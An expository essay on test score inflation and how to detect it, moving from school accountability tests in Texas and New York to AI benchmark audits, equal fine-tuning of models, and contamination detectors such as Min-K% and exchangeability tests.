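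Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Inflation was therefore 0.18, more than half of the apparent gain. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test and 0.15 on NAEP, so inflation was up to 0.34.

Using gains instead of raw scores removes some problems. If pupils always make less effort on NAEP, their scores are lower in both years and the effect cancels out. But the subtraction still assumes that both tests measure what people mean by "reading". If Texas had taught something valuable that NAEP didn't cover, the formula would count the resulting gains as inflation. Some gains were real, because fourth-grade maths scores in Texas also rose substantially on NAEP, and by more than in the rest of the country.

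Inflation also changed comparisons between groups. By 1998 the gap in average scores between Black and white pupils was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP, where it had slightly widened. In a separate sample of 20 Texas schools, pupils who did well on the state maths test tended to do well on another maths test (a correlation of 0.46), but the schools' average scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.02). The sample was small and came from one part of the state, but within it the state test was useless for deciding which schools taught maths well.

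New York had an even larger discrepancy. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average score on the state's eighth-grade maths test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP score did in a four-year period that included those years. State officials publicly admitted that the results were misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

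Nonpartisan Education Review objects that Koretz ignores decades of research on test coaching. Some of that research finds smaller effects, such as those of preparation courses for the SAT, a college entrance exam. These smaller effects are compatible with Koretz's findings because a course lasting a few weeks is a much weaker treatment than several years of a whole school system organising its teaching around one test.

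### Audit items inside the main test

A separate audit test is often unavailable, and pupils may not take one seriously. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed putting audit items into the high-stakes test itself. Some would cover important content that the test normally leaves out. Others would cover the usual content in an unusual style. For example, a Pythagoras question might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. If pupils improve on the ordinary items but not on the audit items, their scores are probably inflated.

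Designers who include audit items from the first year can compare them directly with the ordinary items before anyone has had a chance to prepare, but they don't yet know which shortcuts teachers will find. Waiting a few years lets them target the shortcuts in actual use, but by then scores on the anchor items that link one year's scale to the next may be inflated too. Koretz and Béguin suggest giving both kinds of item to pupils somewhere else, who have no reason to prepare for the test. This would show how hard the audit items really are, but schools elsewhere would gain very little from taking part and might be hard to persuade.

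The first trials took place in New York and compared the gap between scores on ordinary and audit items across different groups of pupils. In many of the trials, the gap was larger for pupils who had just missed the "Proficient" mark the year before, and in poorer schools. Earlier research had found more test preparation in both cases. Other trials found no such differences, perhaps because there were so few audit items. In one of the three studies, each test form had room for at most four. The method seems promising, but these trials do not show that it can reliably measure score inflation.

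### Rebuilding ImageNet and GSM8K

Scores also matter a great deal to AI developers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 publications by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, lists misaligned incentives and gaming of results among the main problems. Companies use scores to market their models, and European regulators plan to use them to help identify models that pose systemic risks. Developers can respond much as teachers do. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that influential benchmarks steer research towards the tasks they contain, which amounts to reallocation by a whole field.

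The early AI audits rebuilt a benchmark with new items. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, did this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers had been comparing their systems on the same test photographs for years. The team collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website as the originals and followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could.

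Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old photographs went with slightly more than a point on the new ones. This suggests that the drop, although it looks like serious inflation, did not come from researchers tuning their systems to quirks of the old test. Such tuning should have reduced the latest systems' lead on the new test.

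The new photographs were probably just harder. The team had shown each photograph to several people and recorded how many thought it matched its category. When the team chose the photographs with the highest agreement, the systems scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. A seemingly minor choice of photographs could therefore move the result by about 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching, though careful, was slightly off. Because only a few people judged each photograph, some unclear ones got high agreement by luck, so the new set was less clear than its agreement scores suggested. Correcting for this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

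In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues described a similar audit of language models, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write more than 1,200 new word problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from AI, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People found the two sets about equally hard and could not reliably pick out a new problem from a group of old ones.

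In the revised version of the study, the worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems also tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation was part of the cause. This is better evidence of inflation than the ImageNet result, but it concerns inflation from seeing the items themselves. GSM1k deliberately copies the style of GSM8K, so it resembles the parallel form of Test B and would miss most of the effect of practising that type of problem.

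### Separating inflation from harder items

Matching the items by human difficulty helps, but items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. A better control, which Koretz and colleagues used in 1991, is to give both tests to people who have not prepared for either. In AI evaluation, this means running both sets of items on models whose training ended before the old benchmark came out.

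Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Old items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained before the benchmark existed | 62% | 57% |
| Model under suspicion | 80% | 66% |

The older model cannot have seen either set, so its 5-point drop must come from harder items or chance. Subtracting it from the suspected model's drop gives an inflation of 14 − 5 = 9 points. This is slightly too low, because a given increase in difficulty lowers a score by fewer points near the top of the scale. The new items are 0.21 harder on the log-odds scale of the item response models described earlier. A model whose true score on the old items was 80% should get about 76% on the new ones, so the inflation on the new set is nearer 10 points.

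This calculation is still necessary when the ranking is stable, because equal preparation can raise every score without changing the order. The Texas schools also show that rankings stay the same only if preparation is fairly even.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can inflate a score without any training by entering many times and reporting only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), documents this on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test unreleased models privately, and Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

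Suppose all the variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating among 10 variants will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 about 20 points too high. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points. A model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of votes, but that lead could still determine the order of closely matched models.

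The site's operators defended private testing as a way for companies to find the version that people like best. That is reasonable if the variants really differ and the company releases the winner. New votes after the release would then gradually remove the effect of luck on its rating. In April 2025, however, Meta advertised the rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

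Singh and colleagues also ran something close to an audit. They trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on a benchmark of similar questions. With the most Arena data, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. The model got much better at producing answers that win Arena-style comparisons but showed no sign of knowing more.

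### Auditing models from 2025 and 2026

The systems tested in the ImageNet and GSM1k studies are now obsolete, but Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues audited newer ones in *MathArena* (2025), using competitions that set new problems every year. They tested models on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination soon after students had taken it, and compared the results with those on the 2024 exam, which had been online for a year. They used human contestants' scores from both years to adjust for any difference in difficulty. Most models scored about 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected from the human scores.

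Leaked problems are the most likely explanation, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Each year has only 30 problems, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. Seeing the same pattern in many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same problems. If the 2024 set happened to suit language models better than it suited teenagers, all the models' scores would appear inflated.

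It is hard to find a control for 2026 models that is neither too weak nor too strong. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than on the semi-private ones, but the semi-private games are harder by design. Older models scored too close to zero on them to show how much of the gap comes from the extra difficulty. School maths problems are too easy to help, since the best models now solve nearly all of them in any version.

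Benchmark designers could avoid part of this problem by planning the audit before they publish, as Koretz and Béguin suggest for schools. For a programming benchmark built from Python bug reports, they might hold back some problems in other languages and some written as vague user complaints. They would test the models available at the time on both the benchmark and the held-back problems, before anyone had trained for either, and repeat the comparison with each new generation. They would also need enough held-back problems to retire some each time.

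## Equal preparation and tests of learning

The defences described so far try to stop test-takers from preparing, or to detect preparation afterwards. The opposite approach is to give everyone the same preparation and then test them.

Practice items are the mildest form of equal preparation. In the FLUX test, for example, children must solve a few correctly before they go on. This ensures that they understand the task, but it can hardly make up for years of unequal experience with diagrams and printed tests. Some psychologists have therefore tried coaching whole groups before testing them.

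### Coaching groups who are new to tests

In an experiment published in 1961, Lloyd and Pidgeon coached European, Indian and African children in South Africa on non-verbal test material. The coaching did not help the three groups equally. If a gap between groups comes from unfamiliarity with the test, the less familiar group should gain more from practice.

In *On the meaning of cross-cultural differences in simple cognitive measures*, Van de Vijver (2008) looked for this pattern among secondary school pupils in Zimbabwe and the Netherlands. The pupils took five reaction-time tests on four consecutive school days. The simplest test required only a quick response to a signal, while the hardest involved mentally adding geometric patterns. The two groups were about equally fast on the simple tests, and the Dutch pupils were faster on the complex ones. But the Zimbabwean pupils improved more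 with retesting, so a single day's results would have exaggerated the difference.

People who start slowly often improve fastest, whatever their background, so unfamiliarity is not the only possible explanation for the gains. Comparing pupils from both countries who had the same score on the first day could separate the two explanations. If these pupils improve equally, their starting level is enough to explain the gains. Family background and digit span also accounted statistically for all the differences between the two groups, which makes it harder to attribute them to the test format alone.

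Results from other countries conflict. Van de Vijver describes a 1971 South African study in which Black students started out much slower than white students on complex reaction-time tasks but sped up more with practice. Arthur Jensen found that practice did not narrow the gap between Black and white Americans. A plausible but untested explanation is that the South African groups differed more in culture and wealth than the American groups did.

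The same coaching can also leave people unequally prepared, because it can help some members of a group and not others. In an American experiment, Guinagh trained children from poor families on Raven's matrices. The white children gained whether their digit span, a measure of short-term memory, was high or low, but among the Black children only those with a high span did better than their control group. Results were similar a month later. Poor short-term memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the white children with low spans did benefit.

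### Test, teach, test again

Dynamic testing makes teaching part of the test. The child takes a test, receives some instruction, and then takes the same test or a similar one. Grigorenko and Sternberg (1998), in *Dynamic Testing*, describe the aim as measuring a person's potential to learn as well as what they have already learned.

Suppose two children each solve 10 of 30 matrix items. After the same lesson, one solves 22 and the other 12. An ordinary test would have given them the same score, but the first child may mainly have needed someone to explain how such puzzles work.

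Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist, developed one of the best-known procedures, the Learning Potential Assessment Device, from his work with immigrant children who did badly on ordinary tests. The examiner works through problems with the child and studies the child's mistakes. If the child keeps answering before looking at the whole figure, the examiner teaches the child to slow down and compare the parts, then tries a new problem. The result is mostly a description of what went wrong and what kind of help worked.

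Milton Budoff, an American psychologist, used a more fixed procedure. Children took a reasoning test, learned strategies for its problems in standard lessons, and took it again. He divided the children into three groups: those who did well on the first test, those who improved after the lessons, and those who did neither. He considered improvement a sign that a child's low first score came from a lack of educational opportunity rather than a lack of ability.

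### The Tanzanian study

Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing intellectual potential in rural Tanzanian school children*, applied the method to children with little experience of such tests. The tasks included sorting, logical puzzles and a version of the game Twenty Questions. Between two rounds of testing, children in the main group had a lesson of roughly five to ten minutes on each task. A control group took both rounds without the lessons.

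The taught children improved more than the control group. Their first and second scores were also less closely related, with a correlation of about 0.3, compared with about 0.8 in the control group. Squaring these correlations shows that first scores could predict about 9% of the variation in second scores with teaching and 64% without it.

The lessons changed which children did best. If they had added five points to everyone's score, the correlation would have stayed near 0.8. Ranking the children by the first test would have given a poor idea of who could do the tasks after a few minutes of help.

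That is a serious problem for the first test, but it does not prove that the second one measured ability better. Some children may have understood these particular lessons more easily, or the lessons may have varied in quality. To settle this, researchers would have to check which score better predicts how the children learn other things.

A larger American project tried dynamic methods in ordinary maths lessons with about 1,500 fourth-graders in Connecticut and New York. *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups* (Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues, 2007) reported that dynamic instruction tended to narrow the achievement gap between minority pupils and others. However, the project assigned whole schools to seven different conditions, so differences between the schools may have affected the results. The finding is also about teaching, so it does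 not show that dynamic methods make good tests.

Sternberg and colleagues, like Michael Cole, do not think any test reveals ability unaffected by learning. They point out that existing knowledge makes further learning easier, so a child who has had years of good schooling may also learn more from a ten-minute lesson. Dynamic testing reduces the advantage of having already seen the puzzle, but not that of having learned how to learn from a teacher.

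### Why gains are hard to measure

The obvious way to measure learning is to subtract the first score from the second. Unfortunately, the result can be much less reliable than either score. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. If both tests have the same reliability and the same spread of scores, then

reliability of the gain = (reliability of each test − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

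If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the gain from one to the other has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Half the variation in gains is then luck, even though both tests are reliable. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what they share, which is mainly real ability, and keeps the luck from both.

If the correlation falls to 0.3, as it did among the taught children in Tanzania, the same formula gives 0.86. The problem is therefore worst when everyone gains about the same amount, because there is little real difference to detect. A group's average gain can still be precise when individual gains are not, since good and bad luck largely cancel out.

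People with low first scores also have more room to improve. If one child goes from 40% to 60% and another from 85% to 95%, the first gains twice as many percentage points. On the log-odds scale used in item response models, however, the first gains 0.81 and the second 1.21, so which child appears to have learned more depends on the scale. Some low scorers were also unlucky on the first test and would have improved without any teaching. Estimating how much of the gain would have happened anyway requires an untaught control group.

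Feuerstein's method lets the examiner adapt the teaching to the child, but another examiner might give better or worse help and reach a different conclusion. Budoff's fixed lessons are fairer in that respect but may miss what a particular child needs. Sternberg and colleagues used a compromise in their individual tests, giving hints in a fixed order and counting how many each child needed. This makes results easier to compare, but it still assumes that the hints suit everyone equally well.

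### Giving every model the same practice

AI researchers can standardize the teaching exactly by fine-tuning every model on the same files. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed equal preparation as a remedy for "training on the test task", where developers prepare a model for the kind of question in a benchmark without using its actual questions. They compare this practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where the elevation of 2,340 metres favoured runners who had trained at altitude. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

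To compare models that had used different amounts of computation, they fitted this formula, given here in words:

accuracy = chance level + slope × max(0, log of computation − threshold) + lead × newer

"Newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so "lead" is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. Equal practice almost eliminated that lead on MMLU and GSM8K.

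They also tested the method on a gap they had created. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice questions, and the copies then led the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the real newer models had. When the originals and the copies both had a further round of the same practice, the copies' lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. This is good evidence that the method can remove an advantage known to come from practice.

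The practice questions can come from outside the benchmark. Practice on multiple-choice questions from other sources also cut the newer models' leads on the multiple-choice versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag from more than 10 points to about 1.

Equal practice also changed comparisons between developers. Before the practice, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of computation.

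### A gap that disappears

Giving every model the same additional practice works because practice has diminishing returns, even though the newer models keep their head start in total practice. In this invented example, every model would score 30% with no practice, and every 20,000 practice questions halve the gap between its score and its ceiling.

| Model | Earlier practice | Ceiling | Score as released | After 20,000 more questions | After 100,000 more questions |
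|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 70% | 30% | 50% | 68.8% |
| B | 40,000 questions | 70% | 60% | 65% | 69.7% |
| C | None | 80% | 30% | 55% | 78.4% |

B leads A by 30 points on release, but the lead shrinks to 15 points after 20,000 more questions and to about 1 point after 100,000. A small amount of shared practice would have left much of the false gap in place. Equal practice can also reveal a real difference, as it does for C, which looks no better than A at first but ends up well ahead of both A and B.

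The example assumes all three models learn at the same speed. If C needed 100,000 questions to halve the distance, it would reach only 55% and come last, despite having the highest ceiling. The ranking would then depend on how much practice the evaluator gave.

### Rankings that agree

If unequal preparation distorts benchmark results, removing it should make different benchmarks agree more about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 models, and tested each on questions outside its training data.

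They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average agreement rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of model pairs to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest improvements was for NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark whose average agreement with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

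Fine-tuning might have made the rankings agree by favoring models that respond well to this sort of training. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. Among models without instruction training, this ranking's average agreement with the later benchmark rankings was 0.78, so the later rankings seem to reflect something the models had before fine-tuning. The average was only 0.51 among models trained to follow instructions.

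The models' range of sizes probably also raises agreement between benchmarks. They have from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model 200 times larger will usually score higher on any benchmark. Size alone cannot explain why agreement rose after fine-tuning, because the models were the same size before it. But agreement might be a good deal lower for today's leading models, which are closer in ability. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as those where more than a fifth of the models did not improve. The method may work less well on benchmarks like those.

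### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute can change scores a lot. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

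Their alternative trains the model on the benchmark's questions without the answers. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and the training rewards whichever answer is most common. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

The model trains on test questions but never sees the answer key, which distinguishes this training from the contamination that evaluators are trying to avoid. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500, accuracy was nearly the same on that half as on the other. The single worked question was essential on a medical benchmark. Without it, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement.

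Wang and Heckel applied the method to a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions that other teams had trained further to improve its reasoning. The reported scores of those versions averaged about 27 points higher than the original's. After equal practice, the difference almost vanished. Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning come from greater familiarity with the task.

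That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The original scores came from other teams' publications, so different test conditions may explain some of the change. More importantly, hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning could have taught the original model to reason better, just as the earlier training may have taught the other versions. If two pupils do equally well after both have taken the same course, the one who took it first may still have learned from it. One family of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, also kept its lead. These models had learned from the outputs of a much stronger one, and evidently gained something that the extra practice did not provide.

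### What equal training cannot equalize

Outsiders often cannot fine-tune the leading commercial models, because the companies do not release their parameters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the companies are at fault. They may be right, but an evaluator still cannot apply the method. The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters and are well behind the current leaders, so it is unclear how much of the difference between today's best models would remain after equal training.

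An evaluator can still put the same worked examples in every model's prompt, the equivalent of giving people practice items. This should help with an unfamiliar format, but it is unlikely to make up for a developer's millions of practice problems. The fuller versions also take longer. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that their method took 6.6 times as long as running the test alone, and ordinary fine-tuning took about 32 times as long. Their method is also poorly suited to programming, where a majority vote means little because correct programs can look quite different.

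Even when it works, equal training measures what a model can do after preparation, while most users get the model as released. On the medical benchmark, Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, scored 21.9% before practice, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after. The higher score is useful to a hospital that plans to fine-tune the model on its own cases, but not to one that plans to use it unchanged.

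In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang (2026) recommends ordinary leaderboards for people who want a model that works immediately, and rankings made after all models receive equal training for people who will adapt one. ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids this choice by measuring how efficiently a released model learns a new game.

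## Statistical checks for items some test-takers have seen

Evaluators who cannot give everyone the same preparation can still check the results for signs of unequal preparation. Someone who has seen a question in advance should do better on it than their other answers would suggest. Psychometricians developed ways to find such questions long before anyone tested a language model, mostly to identify questions that were unfair to a group. The same calculations work for questions that have leaked to a group.

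### Items that favour one group

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. To test for DIF, researchers compare people matched on ability, usually by total score, because a difference in raw success rates may only mean that one group is better at the subject.

Suppose 100 candidates took a preparation course that may have leaked a question, and 100 did not. The numbers are invented:

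| Total score | Course, right | Course, wrong | Others, right | Others, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 60 | 20 |

Overall, 58% of the course group and 65% of the others got the question right, so the question looks slightly harder for the course group. But the course group did better among both low scorers (50% to 25%) and high scorers (90% to 75%). The course had attracted mostly weaker candidates, which hid the group's advantage on this question.

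The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the score bands into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D ÷ N) ÷ Σ(B × C ÷ N)

A and B are the numbers of course candidates who got the item right and wrong, C and D are the same for the other candidates, and N is the total number of candidates in the band. Σ means summing over the bands. Here the top is 40 × 15 ÷ 100 + 18 × 20 ÷ 100 = 9.6, and the bottom is 40 × 5 ÷ 100 + 2 × 60 ÷ 100 = 3.2. The ratio is 3, so a course candidate's odds of getting the item right are three times those of another candidate with a similar total score. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

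ETS, which runs the GRE, puts an item in its most serious category if the ratio is above about 1.9 or below about 0.53 and the result is statistically clear. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines how strict such rules should be and how many test-takers they require.

A flagged item needs a human reviewer, because the group may have studied that topic more or the flag may be due to chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, found in simulations that the method falsely flagged items about as often as statistical theory predicts. If it flags only about 5% of a test's items, many of those flags may therefore be due to chance.

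### Measurement invariance between generations

Measurement invariance applies the same idea to a whole test. In its strict form, the condition is

f(score | ability, group) = f(score | ability)

where f is the distribution of scores. Once we know a person's ability, their group should tell us nothing more about how they are likely to score. A weaker version requires only the expected score to be the same. Researchers often check this with a straight-line model for each part of the test:

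expected score = intercept + loading × ability

If both groups have the same intercepts and loadings, differences in ability explain all the differences in average scores. Suppose every loading is 1, and a later generation scores 0.2 standard deviations higher on vocabulary and arithmetic but 0.8 higher on puzzles. A rise of 0.2 in ability explains the first two gains but leaves 0.6 of the puzzle gain unexplained, so the puzzles are easier for the later generation than for earlier people of equal ability.

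Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked five intelligence tests for this problem. Their data included Dutch results on an adult IQ test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. They also reanalysed two sets of results published by other researchers. Measurement invariance did not hold between generations. Scores on some but not all subtests had shifted by a similar amount for people at every level of ability.

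The Flynn effect therefore could not be read simply as a rise in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. Some of the gain may still be real improvement, and the method cannot identify what caused the rest.

### People who knew the answers in advance

To identify individuals who saw questions in advance, testers look for patterns of answers that would otherwise be very unlikely. For example, two people might each get three of five questions right, one solving the three easiest and the other the three hardest. If the questions have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 under the Rasch model, the second pattern is about 400 times (e⁶) less likely than the first for a person of any given ability. Carelessness or unusual schooling can also produce odd patterns, so testers combine evidence from the whole exam.

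Computerised exams also record response times. A common approach predicts how long a person should take from the question's usual time and the person's general speed. Suppose a hard question usually takes 90 seconds, and a candidate who is normally twice as fast as average answers it correctly in 15. The predicted time is therefore 45 seconds. If the natural logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.4, the answer was 2.7 standard deviations faster than predicted. Fast wrong answers are usually guesses, so fast correct answers to hard questions are more suspicious. Candidates who have seen a question can avoid detection by waiting before they answer.

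Even a good method can flag mostly innocent people, because cheats are rare. If 100 of 100,000 candidates saw the questions, and a method flags half of them and one in 1,000 of the rest, it flags 50 cheats and about 100 innocent people. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate or offer a retest, but not to cancel someone's score.

Someone who has memorised the whole exam may not produce an odd pattern of answers, because their answers alone look like a very able candidate's.

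### Searching the training data

A model's training data exists as files that somebody could search, which gives AI evaluators an option that exam boards lack. The usual method is to look for runs of words that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. This requires access to the data, which outsiders seldom have for the leading models.

The error rate depends on how long a run of text must be to count as a match. A short minimum produces many false alarms, while a long one can miss copies with small edits. Even a long match can mislead. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) give the example of SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia articles. Any model trained on Wikipedia will have seen the passages, but not necessarily the questions.

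The search can't find reworded items. Suppose a benchmark includes "A shop sells pens in packs of six. How many packs must Maya buy to get 42 pens?" The training data might contain "Maya needs 42 pens, and they come six to a pack. How many packs is that?" The longest run of words they share is "How many packs", and a French translation would share almost nothing. But a model that has learned the answer to one version has an advantage on the other.

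*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much of the advantage from exposure remains when test items are reworded. The experiment used 2,048 small database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers. A private fact determined which answer was right, so a model without the fact could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded ones. When the task's data layout or programming interface changed too, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points.

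The rewordings kept the code that linked each task to its fact, which makes the transfer easier than it would be with a real paraphrase. The size of the effect also depends partly on the design, because Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength. But the comparison is unusually clean, since both versions of a model are given the same task and only one was exposed to the fact. It shows that exposure can raise scores on a benchmark even when a search for the benchmark's exact wording finds no match.

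### Looking for words that should have been surprising

Outsiders who cannot see a model's training data can examine the probabilities it assigns to a text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training on a passage raises the probability of the tokens in it.

Shi and colleagues introduced Min-K% in 2023, reasoning that an unfamiliar passage usually contains a few surprising words, while a memorised one contains fewer. The auditor takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms. Suppose a passage has ten tokens and K is 20. If the two lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the score is −1.96. If they are 0.01 and 0.002, it is −5.41. The higher score suggests that the model has seen the passage.

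A model can predict legal boilerplate and formulaic exam questions well even if it has never seen them, and it may still predict a strange poem poorly after training on it several times. Min-K% therefore partly measures how ordinary the text is.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on 11 open models whose training data is known. The middle column gives the chance that a dataset the model trained on scores higher than one it did not train on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

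| Method | Chance of ranking a seen dataset higher | Seen datasets caught, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of all tokens | 0.585 | 12.0% |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 13.4% |
| Probability adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.759 | 14.7% |
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 69.8% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 0.952 | 89.3% |

Min-K% did very badly here. If 10 benchmarks out of 100 had leaked, an auditor using it at this threshold would expect to flag about one of them, along with four or five clean ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that both Min-K% and its successor, Min-K%++, detect verbatim text well but reworded versions less well.

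CoDeC and the method of Lau and colleagues instead put other passages from the same dataset before the one they are testing. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra passages improve its predictions by revealing the dataset's style and vocabulary, but if the model has memorised the text, they tend to interfere. In tests with a small model, extra passages corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11 on one patent it had trained on, but corrected 10 and spoiled 1 on a patent from 2025.

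CoDeC needs token probabilities. Lau and colleagues' method needs only the model's most likely next token, so it can be used on some commercial services. They check 16 positions in each of 100 documents, with and without the extra passages, which takes at most 3,200 requests.

Their unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so some of this success may come from changes in subject or style. The researchers also got no clear result on the five commercial-scale models they tried. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026.

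Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that extra passages rarely change the prediction. If so, this kind of detector becomes less informative as models improve, much as a saturated benchmark does.

### The published order of a benchmark

The exchangeability test of Oren and colleagues protects best against false alarms. Most benchmarks list separate questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the benchmark file should not assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If it does, it has probably trained on the file.

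In the simplest version, the auditor joins the questions into one long text and records the probability the model assigns to it. The auditor then shuffles the questions many times and calculates

p = (number of shuffled orders likelier than the published one + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

If none of 99 shuffled orders is more likely under the model than the published order, p is 0.01, meaning that a clean model would produce a result that extreme only 1% of the time. To get much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks. In each block, they compare the likelihood of the published order with the average for the shuffled orders. They then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

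They checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text plus ten test sets, some repeated more often than others. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies.

The auditor doesn't need the model's parameters or training data, but does need its token probabilities, which many commercial services no longer provide. A developer can also easily defeat the test, even by accident, by shuffling the questions before training or feeding them to the model one at a time, because the model then doesn't learn the published order. Paraphrasing or translating the questions would probably weaken the signal too, and Oren and colleagues claim only to detect verbatim copies.

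The guarantee against false alarms fails if the order of the questions is meaningful. Oren and colleagues suspected this was true of at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, because the test flagged models that could not have seen them. The rest of their audit covered four popular models on eight benchmarks, and nearly all the results were unremarkable. Mistral-7B had p = 0.001 on one set of grade-school science questions, but in a study with about 30 such tests, chance would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time.

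*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to 7-billion-parameter models and multilingual benchmarks, and found contamination in every model except the base version of Gemma. Results on four benchmarks were significant for all three instruction-trained models the paper names. One of these benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, so its order is not arbitrary, which weakens that finding. However, order alone would not explain why the test found no contamination in base Gemma.

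### How the detectors do in realistic audits

Researchers mostly developed these methods on models with simple, well-documented training. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods under conditions closer to a real audit, with small benchmarks and models trained in several stages. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

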